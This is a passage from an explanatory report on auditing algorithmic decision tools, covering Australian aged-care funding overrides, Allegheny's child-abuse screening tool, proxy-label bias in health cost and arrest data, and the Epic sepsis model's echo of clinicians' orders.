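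The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that officials could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases, which the government announced in July. Assessors use it to refer doubtful results to the department, but the Ombudsman doubted that it was enough. The government expects to open a further review route, for exceptional circumstances, in January 2027, and has promised to publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reports a budget of A$18.1 million for reviewing and refining the funding algorithm.

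In November 2026 a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in an interim report, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. Senators argued that the algorithms frequently understate need, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a rewritten press account. The account also reports that more than 6,400 people died while waiting for their funding. That figure mainly concerns the length of the queue and doesn't show how many of those people the software had placed at the wrong level or too far down the list.

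### The record that disappears with the override

Overrides produce data that can expose failures, although most of the argument about them in Australia concerns fairness to the individual. Each time an assessor replaces a result, the agency can store the person's answers with the algorithm's level and the assessor's level. If assessors raised the level for 40 per cent of people with motor neurone disease and for 3 per cent of everyone else, the agency would know within weeks which cases to examine, without waiting for a family to appeal. Unlike complaints, overrides can also reveal people whom the algorithm gave too much.

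When the government removed the override, it also removed this record. The Medical Republic reports that department officials could not tell the Senate inquiry how many times assessors had challenged the algorithm's result. Assessors probably still disagreed with some results, and some may have adjusted the inputs instead, since an assessor who cannot change the level can still choose a more severe answer to a borderline question. An investigator would then find answers that fit the results fairly well, and could not easily tell which ones assessors had adjusted.

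An agency can record where assessors disagree with an algorithm without letting them overrule it. Before showing assessors the algorithm's level, it could ask them to write down the level they would choose. This would not help the person who gets too little money that day.

### When staff saw the wrong scores

A software fault allowed researchers to test how well overrides work as a signal. Since August 2016, workers on the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which calls to investigate. The tool's designers trained two models on calls from April 2010 to July 2014. For each child, one model estimates the probability that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and the other estimates the probability that someone will call about the child again. The software converts each probability into a rank from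 1 to 20 and displays the highest rank for any child in the call.

The county wants to know which children are in danger, but both labels, placement and a second call, record how other people respond to suspected danger. Officials decide on placement, and whether someone calls again depends partly on who is watching the family.

The first label also complicates monitoring, because placement follows an investigation and the score affects who gets one. Suppose 30 per cent of high-scoring children go into care if the county investigates, and none do otherwise. If workers investigate 58 per cent of these children, 17 per cent go into care. If the score leads workers to investigate 71 per cent, the figure rises to 21 per cent, and the high scores look more accurate even though the children are no different.

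Some time after launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the models' inputs. Workers had therefore seen some wrong scores, though most were right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared both the displayed and recalculated scores with workers' decisions up to December 2017. They also had decisions from the 19 months before launch. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families already under investigation, and calls without a score, which left 11,802 calls.

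The tool marks a call for "mandatory" investigation if any child has a placement rank of 18 or more, but a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls, before and after launch | about 45% |
| Correct score calls for the mandatory mark, before launch | 58% |
| Correct score calls for the mandatory mark, after launch | 71% |
| Displayed as mandatory | 66% |
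| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, other calls | around 30% |

Workers paid attention to the tool, since they investigated more of the highest-risk calls after launch. But they also compensated for some of its errors. When a displayed score between 11 and 15 was too low, they investigated about twice as often as for other calls with the same displayed score. Among calls that should have received the mandatory mark, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at catching scores that were too high, and clearly discounted these only in the top range.

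The visits that followed suggest the workers had good reasons. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 per cent of the others.

The workers could still consult the county's own records, which contained the correct family histories, and they had learned to make these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts probably helped, though they could not test this. They also wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. If the tool had displayed its inputs, the workers might have noticed the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the original records.

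It is encouraging that the workers corrected for missing facts they could look up elsewhere. This does not show that they would notice a badly chosen label, because the researchers' "correct" score was itself a prediction of placement and repeat calls. If those labels overstate the danger in poor families, for example, a worker who has spent years in the same agency may share the assumption and see no reason to override the score. The same agency also decides whether to open a case after a visit, so that decision does not settle whether the labels are sound.

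The workers also seem to have compensated for the fault without discovering it, since each override was a decision about one family and a pattern would show only if someone counted them. Even without corrected scores, the county could have noticed that workers declined to investigate a third of the calls marked mandatory, and looked for what those calls had in common.

Some overrides will reflect prejudice or habit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alex Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones. They also describe a Maryland study of recommended sentences that officials had miscalculated. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but followed mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The Kentucky pattern is not universal. In Allegheny County, the share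 of calls that workers investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children after the software launched. Still, a cluster of overrides shows where people and software disagree, and someone then has to find out which is right.

### Cases decided without the score

Unlike complaints and overrides, a random sample can reveal a failure without anybody first noticing a problem. The institution picks a small share of cases by lottery and handles them without regard to the score.

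One version hides the score from staff to show how they would decide without it. Allegheny County has a rough substitute in its decisions from before the tool's launch, when workers declined to investigate 42 per cent of the calls that the tool would have marked mandatory. The substitute is rough because other things may have changed since then. A lottery run alongside the tool would avoid that problem.

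Another version takes the decision away from staff as well, by investigating a random sample of low-scoring calls. This addresses the problem of selective labels, because an agency that ignores low-scoring calls never learns what investigating them would have found, however accurate its predictions are for high-scoring calls. Suppose a county gets 10,000 low-scoring calls a year, investigates 400 of them at random, and finds that 32 families, or 8 per cent, need help. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 6 and 11 per cent, which would mean the county is missing between 600 and 1,100 families a year.

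The sample has to be fairly large, particularly for comparing groups. If only 50 of the 400 families belong to a minority and 4 of those need help, the rate is again 8 per cent, but the plausible range is about 3 to 19 per cent. Random selection also raises ethical problems, because an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family, and a lottery that withholds care from people who clearly need it would be hard to defend. A lottery is easier to justify if it only adds help or scrutiny, or if it is confined to borderline cases where nobody knows the right answer.

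A lottery also leaves the measure of success unchanged. If the county judges its 400 investigations by whether social workers open a case, and social workers are quicker to open one for poor families, the random sample will contain the same bias, because random selection only corrects for which families are investigated.

### Outcomes that someone else records

To escape that bias, an institution needs a measure of the target that comes from a different process. The hospital study used blood tests. A child protection agency might use injuries treated in hospital, which doctors record whether or not anyone has called the hotline. For home care, an agency could link each funding level to later falls, emergency admissions and moves into nursing homes. If people at one level later fell far more often than others with similar answers, the agency would have reason to examine how the tool had placed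 them, even if none had complained.

Such measures tend to be narrow. Hospital records miss neglect that leaves no injury, and a woman who gets too little help with washing may never fall. The measures also arrive late, and the service itself affects them, as tutoring affected the school's dropout records. A group may therefore have few falls because it is healthy or because it is well cared for.

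## How can an investigator test whether the label is at fault?

An investigator who has a second measure of the target can test whether a failure comes from the label. The hospital study did this with a few comparisons that also work for other systems. This is harder when nobody records the target, as with crime.

### The procedure

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write $Y^*$ for the target and $Y$ for the proxy label, which were $Y$ and $\tilde Y$ in the hiring example. Let $R$ be the score and $G$ the group. The test then has six steps:

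1. Write down the target, $Y^*$, in words that do not mention the label.
2. Find one or more measures of $Y^*$ that do not come from the label.
3. Compare the target at equal score, $E[Y^*\mid R=r,\,G=g]$, across groups.
4. Compare the label at equal score, $E[Y\mid R=r,\,G=g]$.
5. Compare the label at equal target, $E[Y\mid Y^*=y,\,G=g]$.
6. Train a new model on another label, keep the inputs and method the same, and see whom each model selects.

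Writing down the target can be difficult. Staff at CarCorp could not agree on what made a good lead, and an investigator who accepts "expected cost" as the target has nothing left to test. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which they credit to Chouldechova and colleagues. The investigator imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly, then lists the concerns that remain. These cannot be about accuracy, so they are often about the label. The test needs no data, but it only finds problems that the participants can think of.

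For the second step, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues describe outcome cross-validation. The investigator trains a model on one label and checks its predictions against several other outcomes that experts consider reasonable stand-ins for the target. A child protection agency might have records of substantiated allegations, repeat calls, foster placements and hospital stays. Agreement between these outcomes is stronger evidence if different people recorded them. The agency decides both substantiation and placement, so those two could agree simply because both reflect its habits.

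### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 people at every need level from 1 to 5. Care costs $2,000 a year per level of need in A and $1,500 in B, perhaps because people in B find it harder to get to a doctor. A score predicts each person's cost exactly, and a programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of $6,000 or more. The last column shows whom the programme would admit if it ranked people by need and split ties evenly between the groups.

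| Need level | Cost in A | Cost in B | Admitted by cost | Admitted by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 | 100 from each | 100 from each |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 | 100 from each | 100 from each |
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 | 100 from A | 50 from each |
| 2 | $4,000 | $3,000 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,500 | Nobody | Nobody |

The programme admits 300 people from A and 200 from B, so B gets 40 per cent of the 500 places although the groups are equally needy. At a score of $6,000, people in A have a need level of 3 and people in B a level of 4. Both groups have the same costs at that score, so the score is perfectly calibrated for the label. At equal need, people in B cost a quarter less. Ranking the same people by need gives each group 250 places.

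The average need level of the people admitted is 4.2 under both rankings, because the change swaps 50 people at level 3 in A for 50 people at level 3 in B. A hospital that checked only whether its programme was reaching needy patients overall would see no difference.

The result also depends on the threshold. If the programme admitted everyone at $4,500 or above, it would take people at need levels 3 to 5 from both groups, and B would have half the places even though cost still understated its need. This happens partly because need comes in whole levels here, but an investigator should compare selections at several thresholds before she treats equal shares as a sign that the label is sound.

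### What each pattern of results implies

| Target at equal score | Label at equal score | Label at equal target | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs | Same | Differs | The label is at fault |
| Differs | Differs | Same | The model predicts the label badly for some group |
| Differs | Differs | Differs | Both faults may be present |
| Same | Differs | Differs | The model's errors cancel out the label's bias |
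| Same | Same | Same | No sign of label choice bias between these groups |

The worked example and the hospital study both fit the top row. Correcting a model's errors can do harm if those errors offset the label's bias, even partly. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) describes such a case, in a cost model trained on the synthetic copy of the hospital's data. Without race among the inputs, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score, and Black patients had more chronic conditions. An analyst who trusted the cost figures would conclude that the model scored Black patients too high. The obvious fix, adding race as an input, made costs at a given score roughly equal but widened the gap in chronic conditions, because the model could now lower its predictions for Black patients to match what the health system actually spent on them.

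If an investigator retrains the model with only the label changed and it selects a different group, the choice of label matters, but this result alone doesn't show which label is better. If the selected group stays the same, the old label may be fine, or the new one may share its bias.

### Why this bias is hard to detect

Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who both worked on the hospital study, argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) that bias from a mismeasured label is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. According to Mhasawade and colleagues, this is because evaluating a model against the proxy label masks the unfairness.

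Testing a model on held-out records will show larger errors for a group that the model fits badly, but will not reveal a biased label, because those records use the same label.

The claim seems right when a biased label is compared with poor fit. It is less clear when a biased label is compared with selective labels, because a bank has no repayment records for the applicants it rejected, while a hospital with a biased cost label may already have the blood tests it needs to check that label. The hospital's main difficulty is suspecting the label in the first place.

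### What causal diagrams add

A causal diagram shows variables as points, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Mhasawade and colleagues use such diagrams to distinguish labels that the target causes from labels that cause the target. If the target is illness and the label is spending, the target causes the label. If a school wants to know how much pupils learn and uses attendance as the label, the label causes the target, because attending lessons causes learning.

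The right test depends on whether the target causes the label or the label causes the target. If the target causes the label, the label is unbiased when people with the same $Y^*$ have the same distribution of $Y$ whatever their group, which is what step 5 checks. If the label causes the target, the investigator has to compare $E[Y^*\mid Y=y,\,G=g]$ across groups instead. For the school, this means checking whether pupils with the same attendance learn the same amount on average in each group. Comparing attendance among pupils who have learned the same amount could show a gap even when attendance is a fair label, if one group attends less on average and other things also affect learning.

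A diagram also helps an investigator judge how much a second measure can prove. If the target causes that measure and nothing else links the measure to the group, a gap in the measure between groups at equal score implies a gap in the target. Finding no gap proves less, because a noisy measure can hide a real difference. Mhasawade and colleagues saw this in a simulation of 10,000 people. A model trained on a biased label looked fair when checked against that label, but unfair when checked against the true outcome or either of two unbiased second measures. The gap was smaller on the noisier of those two measures.

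Guerdan, Wu and colleagues add the institution's decision to the diagram, with arrows from it to both the target and the label, because enrolling a patient can change both her health and her costs. For such cases, they list four sources of bias besides measurement error, including selective labels and the effect of the intervention itself. An investigator has to distinguish these from a bad label. If the decision cannot affect the outcome, measurement error is the only one of the five that applies.

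Drawing the diagram requires knowledge that is not in the data. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs at least one unbiased measure, and that it is unclear how anyone could identify a biased label without one.

### Arrest as a label for offending

Courts in the US use risk assessment tools that predict whether a person will be arrested again, but judges want to know whether the person will commit another crime. Nobody has a full record of crimes, so an investigator cannot carry out step 3. The investigator can still compare the label with a partial record of the target, the offences that police know about.

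Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested whether arrests are a valid proxy for offending, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White, and calculated how often each kind of offence led to an arrest.

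| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

This compares how often the label (an arrest) is recorded for each group when the target (an offence) is the same, incident by incident. Taken at face value, the result suggests that violent arrests understate offending by Black people more than by White people, the opposite of what many critics of these tools would expect. However, much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar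 rates. Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and 5 per cent of those with a White one, so its low arrest rate produced most of the difference across the state.

Two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, might each have a 30 per cent chance of committing a simple assault that police hear about. Their chances of being arrested for it would be about 8 per cent in Memphis and 16 per cent in Nashville. A statewide tool that ignores location would give both people the same score, which is correct for their behaviour but poorly calibrated for arrest in both cities. An auditor who had only arrest data might try to correct this by adding the city as an input, which would make the person in Nashville look twice as dangerous. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues warn about this sort of repair, which is the same mistake as adding race to the hospital's cost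 model.

There are two proposed explanations for why arrest rates are lower where more offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data do not show which is right, and differences in how police departments record crimes could also contribute.

Some criminologists had treated violent arrests as a nearly unbiased label, partly because the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims describe in surveys. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues reply that the two can match on average despite large differences between places and offences, and they found such differences. Other research suggests that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. A label that counts any arrest may therefore combine biases in opposite directions.

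The second measure also has serious gaps. In 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police, according to a national survey, so the true arrest rates per crime are lower than those in the table. If people in Memphis report fewer assaults than people in Nashville, the real difference between the cities is larger than it looks. The FBI data also lack identifiers for offenders, so investigators can't use them to follow one person over time, which they would need to do to correct a prediction of re-arrest.

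### Bounds and corrections when the target is missing

An investigator who cannot observe the target can use a sensitivity analysis to work out how inaccurate the label would have to be to change her conclusion. Suppose police re-arrest 40 per cent of the people with a certain score in each of two groups, so that the tool looks calibrated. If anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent of the remaining people in each group could have reoffended without being arrested, the true rate of reoffending lies between 43 and 52 per cent in each group. The rates could then differ by as much as nine percentage points in either direction.

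An apparent gap can be just as fragile. If the re-arrest rates are 40 and 43 per cent, a hidden share of 5 per cent in the lower group and none in the higher one would close the gap. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) applied a framework of this type to two criminal justice data sets and found that even small biases in the labels could call an analysis into question. A sensitivity analysis can show that a claim of fairness rests on an assumption nobody has checked, but it doesn't show that the label is biased.

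Measurement-error models go further and try to recover the target. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, let $\alpha$ be the chance that the label records an event that did not happen, and $\beta$ the chance that it misses one that did. If these chances are the same for everyone, then for a person with features $x$

$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\alpha+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,P(Y^*=1\mid x),$$

and therefore

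$$P(Y^*=1\mid x)=\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

For the person in Memphis, $\beta$ is 0.74. If we ignore wrongful arrests, $\alpha$ is 0, and dividing the 7.8 per cent chance of arrest by 0.26 gives the original 30 per cent. The answer depends heavily on $\beta$. If police make an arrest for only 20 per cent of assaults, $\beta$ is 0.8 and the same calculation gives 39 per cent.

The assumption that error rates are the same for everyone fails for arrests, since they vary by city and by offence. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues also ran a regression adjusting for the circumstances of each crime. The estimated link between the offender's race and arrest changed in size and direction depending on which incidents they included, so it would be a poor basis for a single correction factor.

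Decisions also complicate the correction. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, who found that cost was a worse guide to need among enrolled patients, built a method that corrects for measurement error, treatment effects and selection bias together. It requires the error rates, which the investigator must again get from another source.

An investigator may be able to estimate how many events a label misses by comparing two records that miss events for unrelated reasons. If police have records of 40 out of every 100 assaults that a hospital treated, and the two kinds of record miss assaults independently, then police have records of roughly 40 per cent of all assaults. Statisticians use more elaborate versions of this reasoning to estimate error rates from several imperfect measures. But independence is doubtful here, since a victim who needs hospital treatment is probably also more likely to talk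 to the police, which would make the 40 per cent estimate too high.

### When an extra feature makes predictions of the target worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a result about inputs that can also serve as a test of the label. Let $\hat Y_X$ be the best prediction of the label from the existing inputs $X$, let $\hat Y_{X,Z}$ be the best prediction after adding a feature $Z$, and let $D=\hat Y_{X,Z}-\hat Y_X$ be the change that the new feature makes. A compact way to write their theorem is

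$$E\big[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y^*)^2\big]-E\big[(\hat Y_X-Y^*)^2\big]=E[D^2]-2\,E[D\,Y^*].$$

The left side is the increase in squared error on the target. On the right, $E[D^2]$ measures the size of the change in predictions and can't be negative. $E[D\,Y^*]$ is positive if the feature tends to raise predictions for people whose target is higher than that of others with the same $X$. If it is less than half of $E[D^2]$, adding the feature makes predictions of the target worse. A feature that moves predictions in the right direction on average can therefore still increase the error by changing them too much. With the label in place of the target, the right side becomes $-E[D^2]$, so adding a feature never increases the error of the best prediction of the label.

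Their main example is policing. Suppose people in two districts each commit two offences a year on average, and police make an arrest for half of the offences in one district and a quarter in the other. One person from each district was arrested once last year. The person in the lightly policed district has probably offended more, because police there miss more offences. If offending rates in both districts follow a gamma distribution with a mean and variance of 2, that person will commit 2.4 offences next year on average, and the person in the heavily policed district 2.0. But the person in the heavily policed district will be arrested more often, 1.0 times on average compared with 0.6. A model that predicts arrests and has the district as an input will therefore rank the two people in the wrong order for offending, while a model without the district will treat them alike.

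It is unclear whether real districts resemble this example. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. The re-arrest data were real, but they simulated offending because nobody had recorded it. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area. The smaller model predicted offending better when they assumed that people arrested in such areas offend less than others of the same age and arrest record. The larger model predicted it better when they assumed that those people offend enough more than the others.

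High-policing areas were defined by their disproportionate number of arrests, which could result from more police attention per offence or simply more offences. In the FBI data, police agencies with larger shares of Black offenders tended to have more officers per resident but lower arrest rates for simple assault, so it isn't safe to assume that more police means a higher chance of arrest for each violent crime.

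An investigator who can measure the target for even a small sample can use the theorem as a test. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that when the label differs from the target only by independent random noise, adding information generally improves predictions of both. So if adding a feature improves predictions of the label but worsens predictions of the target by more than chance would explain, the label must differ systematically from the target. The test also shows which feature is involved.

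Features that have little to do with the target are good candidates to check. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* mentions a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None is relevant to strokes, but all are more common in the records of people who use a lot of health care. The checklist treats this as a fault in the model's design. The label may be partly responsible, because a stroke enters the records only if the patient reaches a doctor who diagnoses it.

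### Label bias and proxy features together

The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* help explain why retraining on another label sometimes changes very little. To add label bias, the researchers changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones before training, then tested each model on unaltered records. They measured how much less often each model correctly classified favourable cases in that group than in the other.

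In a data set on income, switching the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women raised this gap from 8 to 21 percentage points, and switching all of them raised it to 55. The other inputs predicted gender well. Given a random man and a random woman, a simple model could use those inputs to tell which was which 93 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for ethnicity in a data set on employment was 68 per cent. Switching every favourable label there raised the gap only from 5 to 9 points, which could have been chance. When the researchers deleted the features most closely related to the group one at a time, the same amount of label bias did less damage.

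An investigator with the training data can run the same check on how well the inputs predict group membership. If they predict it well, even a slight bias in the label is worth investigating. The label can still be wrong for individuals even if the inputs predict group membership poorly.

Collecting more records about the disadvantaged group did not reliably help. When a fifth of the group's favourable labels were switched, leaving the group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, though most of these differences were small relative to the variation between runs.

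The researchers also propose a way to detect label bias without outside data. It compares how well a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases in each group, on the theory that corrupted labels make one group's cases harder to separate. This should work when the corruption is haphazard, as it was in their experiments, where they switched randomly chosen labels. But in the worked example, the model separates high-cost from low-cost people perfectly in both groups, so the method would detect no bias even though B's costs understate its need by a quarter. Labels that are wrong in a predictable way don't make a group's cases harder to separate, and spending labels are probably wrong in a fairly predictable way.

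### Hospital injuries as an outside check

An investigator could use injuries treated in hospital as an outside check on the Allegheny screening tool, which was trained on placements and repeat calls. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues list hospitalisation among the outcomes that child protection agencies may track.

An investigator would link the children in past calls to hospital records and compare injury rates across scores. If injuries rise with the score, the score reflects more than the agency's own behaviour. To look for label choice bias, she would then compare groups of children with the same score. If, for example, 6 in 100 of the highest-scoring children from group A and 9 in 100 from group B later need treatment for an injury, the scores may understate the danger to group B's children.

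Other possible explanations are that Group B lives near busier roads, or that its families go to an emergency department for injuries that others take to a family doctor. An investigator can check by looking at an outcome that should be unrelated to abuse, such as admissions for childhood cancer. If those admissions also rise with the score, the score may partly reflect which families use hospitals. This tests what Guerdan, Wu and colleagues call discriminant validity, which requires that predictions not correlate with an outcome conceptually distinct from the target.

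The investigator must also decide which injuries to count. Counting only those that doctors attribute to abuse brings in the doctors' suspicions, which may fall more readily on poor families. Counting every injury avoids this but adds many playground accidents. If investigating a high-scoring family prevents an injury, an accurate score will look less accurate than it is. Doctors also call the hotline, so some injuries will have led to the calls that the tool scores. Counting only injuries that happen after the call would solve part of that problem.

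### When the second measure is wrong too

Random errors in the second measure matter less when the investigator compares the target at equal score than when she compares the label at equal target. In the first comparison, she averages a measure such as a count of illnesses at each score, so counts that are too high largely cancel those that are too low. In the second, she uses the count to match people, and the errors do not cancel. Suppose that group A's average need is 3 and group B's is 4, and that a fifth of the variation in measured need is noise. Among people with a measured need of 3, the average true need is about 3.0 in A and 3.2 in B, because a reading of 3 is more likely to be too low in the needier group. If care costs $2,000 per level of need in both groups, B will appear to cost $400 more at equal need, although the label is fair.

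In the hospital study, Black patients were sicker on average, so this random noise would have made them appear to cost more than equally sick White patients. Instead, they appeared to cost less, so the noise does not explain the finding and may have made the cost gap look smaller than it was.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. In the worked example, the obstacles that keep people in B from seeing a doctor might also keep a quarter of their need out of the records. Someone in B with a true need of 4 would then have a recorded need of 3 and a cost of $6,000, the same as someone in A with a need of 3. Across the two groups, people with the same score would have the same recorded need, and people with the same recorded need would have the same cost. A model retrained on recorded need would rank people just as the cost model did. None of these comparisons would reveal the fault, and B would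 still get 40 per cent of the places.

All of these tests depend on the second measure, and an investigator can't tell from the calculation whether that measure shares the label's fault. If she suspects that it does, she will learn little from another column in the same hospital's records. A small survey that examines everyone in a random sample, including people who haven't seen a doctor in years, would be more useful.

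## How is a bad label told apart from other faults?

A second measure of the target can show that a system selects the wrong people, but a bad label is only one possible reason. An investigator can list the faults that could cause the error, then choose tests whose results would differ depending on which fault is present, as doctors do with illnesses in differential diagnosis.

| Fault | Typical signature | Test that isolates it | Access the test needs |
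|---|---|---|---|
| Bad label | The score fits the label in every group but misses a second measure of the target | Compare label and target at equal score, then retrain on another label | Scores, later outcomes and a second measure; training data for the retraining |
| Score that echoes a decision already taken | The score looks accurate over the whole record but not before staff act | Count only the scores given before the first human action | Scores and staff actions, each with its time |
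| Changed population | The system passes tests on past data and fails after launch or at a new site | Weight the old records to resemble the new population and test again | Individual records from both periods, and a way to score them |
| Error in code or data | Results contradict the written rule, or the rule rests on faulty records | Recalculate single cases by hand, and check the records behind the rule | The written rule, people's inputs and results, and the source data |
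| Predicting need when benefit matters | The score finds needy people accurately, but their outcomes don't improve | Offer the service by lottery at each level of the score | Scores, later outcomes and the authority to run an experiment |

Several faults can occur together. It makes sense to check for errors in code or data early, because every other test relies on the recorded scores being the ones the designers intended. In Allegheny County, database queries returned zeros for some inputs, so an audit of the displayed scores would have confused the effects of the labels with those of the queries.

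### A score that echoes the doctor: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids is associated with fewer deaths. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model meant to warn doctors before sepsis set in, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

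Researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model in 2021. Liu and colleagues note that the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. Alerts on a random 18 per cent of patients would have caught about 18 per cent of the sepsis cases. The model caught 33 per cent, so its scores contained some information, but the validation did not show where that information came from.

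At least three of the faults in the table could have been involved. The label is suspect because Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment and care that patients received, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), whereas the Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria from two federal agencies. The population is suspect because Epic had developed the model at three health care organisations that did not include Michigan. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The inputs are suspect because they included antibiotics, which doctors often give when they already suspect an infection.

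The last possibility, an echo, occurs when the model's inputs reflect a decision that someone has already made. For example, a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the record and the model's score rises. When the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis a few hours later, the model appears to have predicted it. Earlier decisions can also affect the outcomes a model learns from. One pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively.

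Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, split their data by time to test whether predictions merely echoed clinicians' decisions. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and had the time of every score and order. In 85 per cent of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. An alert after those orders probably gave staff little new information.

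Suppose a patient's scores are 2, 3, 3, 14 and 21, and her doctor orders a blood culture after the third score. Michigan's alert threshold was 6. If the researchers count every score before she meets the sepsis criteria, her highest is 21, so the model is credited with detecting her sepsis. It is recorded as missing her if they count only the scores before the doctor's order, because the highest of those is 3. The table below gives the results for all patients. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

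| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the first such order, the model did no better than chance. The 5 per cent in the last column is roughly the share of all stays that involved sepsis.

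Some of the fall occurs because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less information. The median record held 22 orders at that point, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. The evaluation also uses the highest score from each stay, so a patient whose record stops early has fewer chances to reach a high one. To account for the reduced data, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. The same change of cut-off lowered that model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's from 0.62 to 0.47.

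About 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop might have happened to any model, and the other 0.06 looks like the echo. This split is very rough because the two models differ in other ways and nursing scores may also reflect suspicion. But when the researchers grouped patients by how much data their records held, Epic's model did worse before treatment in all five groups, although the gap narrowed as the data increased.

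Kamran and colleagues did not need Epic's formula to find the problem. They knew that antibiotics were among the inputs and suspected them, but the split would have exposed the problem even if they had not known. The split is less useful for identifying which input is responsible. Accuracy dropped most when they cut the record at the first blood culture and least when they cut it at the first order for fluids, but this may reflect when doctors order each of these rather than how the model weighs them.

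*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found similar timing in two county emergency departments, where the median alert came zero minutes before sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Epic responded to the Michigan study by saying several organisations had published on the model's benefits for patients. A late alert could still help, for instance by getting a busy team to act sooner on a suspicion, but Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no faster when a hospital used the model.

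Epic released a second version in 2022, which replaced the original regression formula with a large set of decision trees that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version also addressed earlier concerns about the method, including the antibiotic inputs and the comparison with non-clinical outcome labels.

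The test of the newer version covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before the first order that suggested a doctor had recognised sepsis. At Michigan, moving the cut-off earlier, to that first order, lowered the AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.80. The original version ran silently alongside for comparison and did worse at every site. This result is useful for the argument about interpretability because the newer version, a large set of trees, is harder to read than the original regression formula but passed the test that the original had failed.

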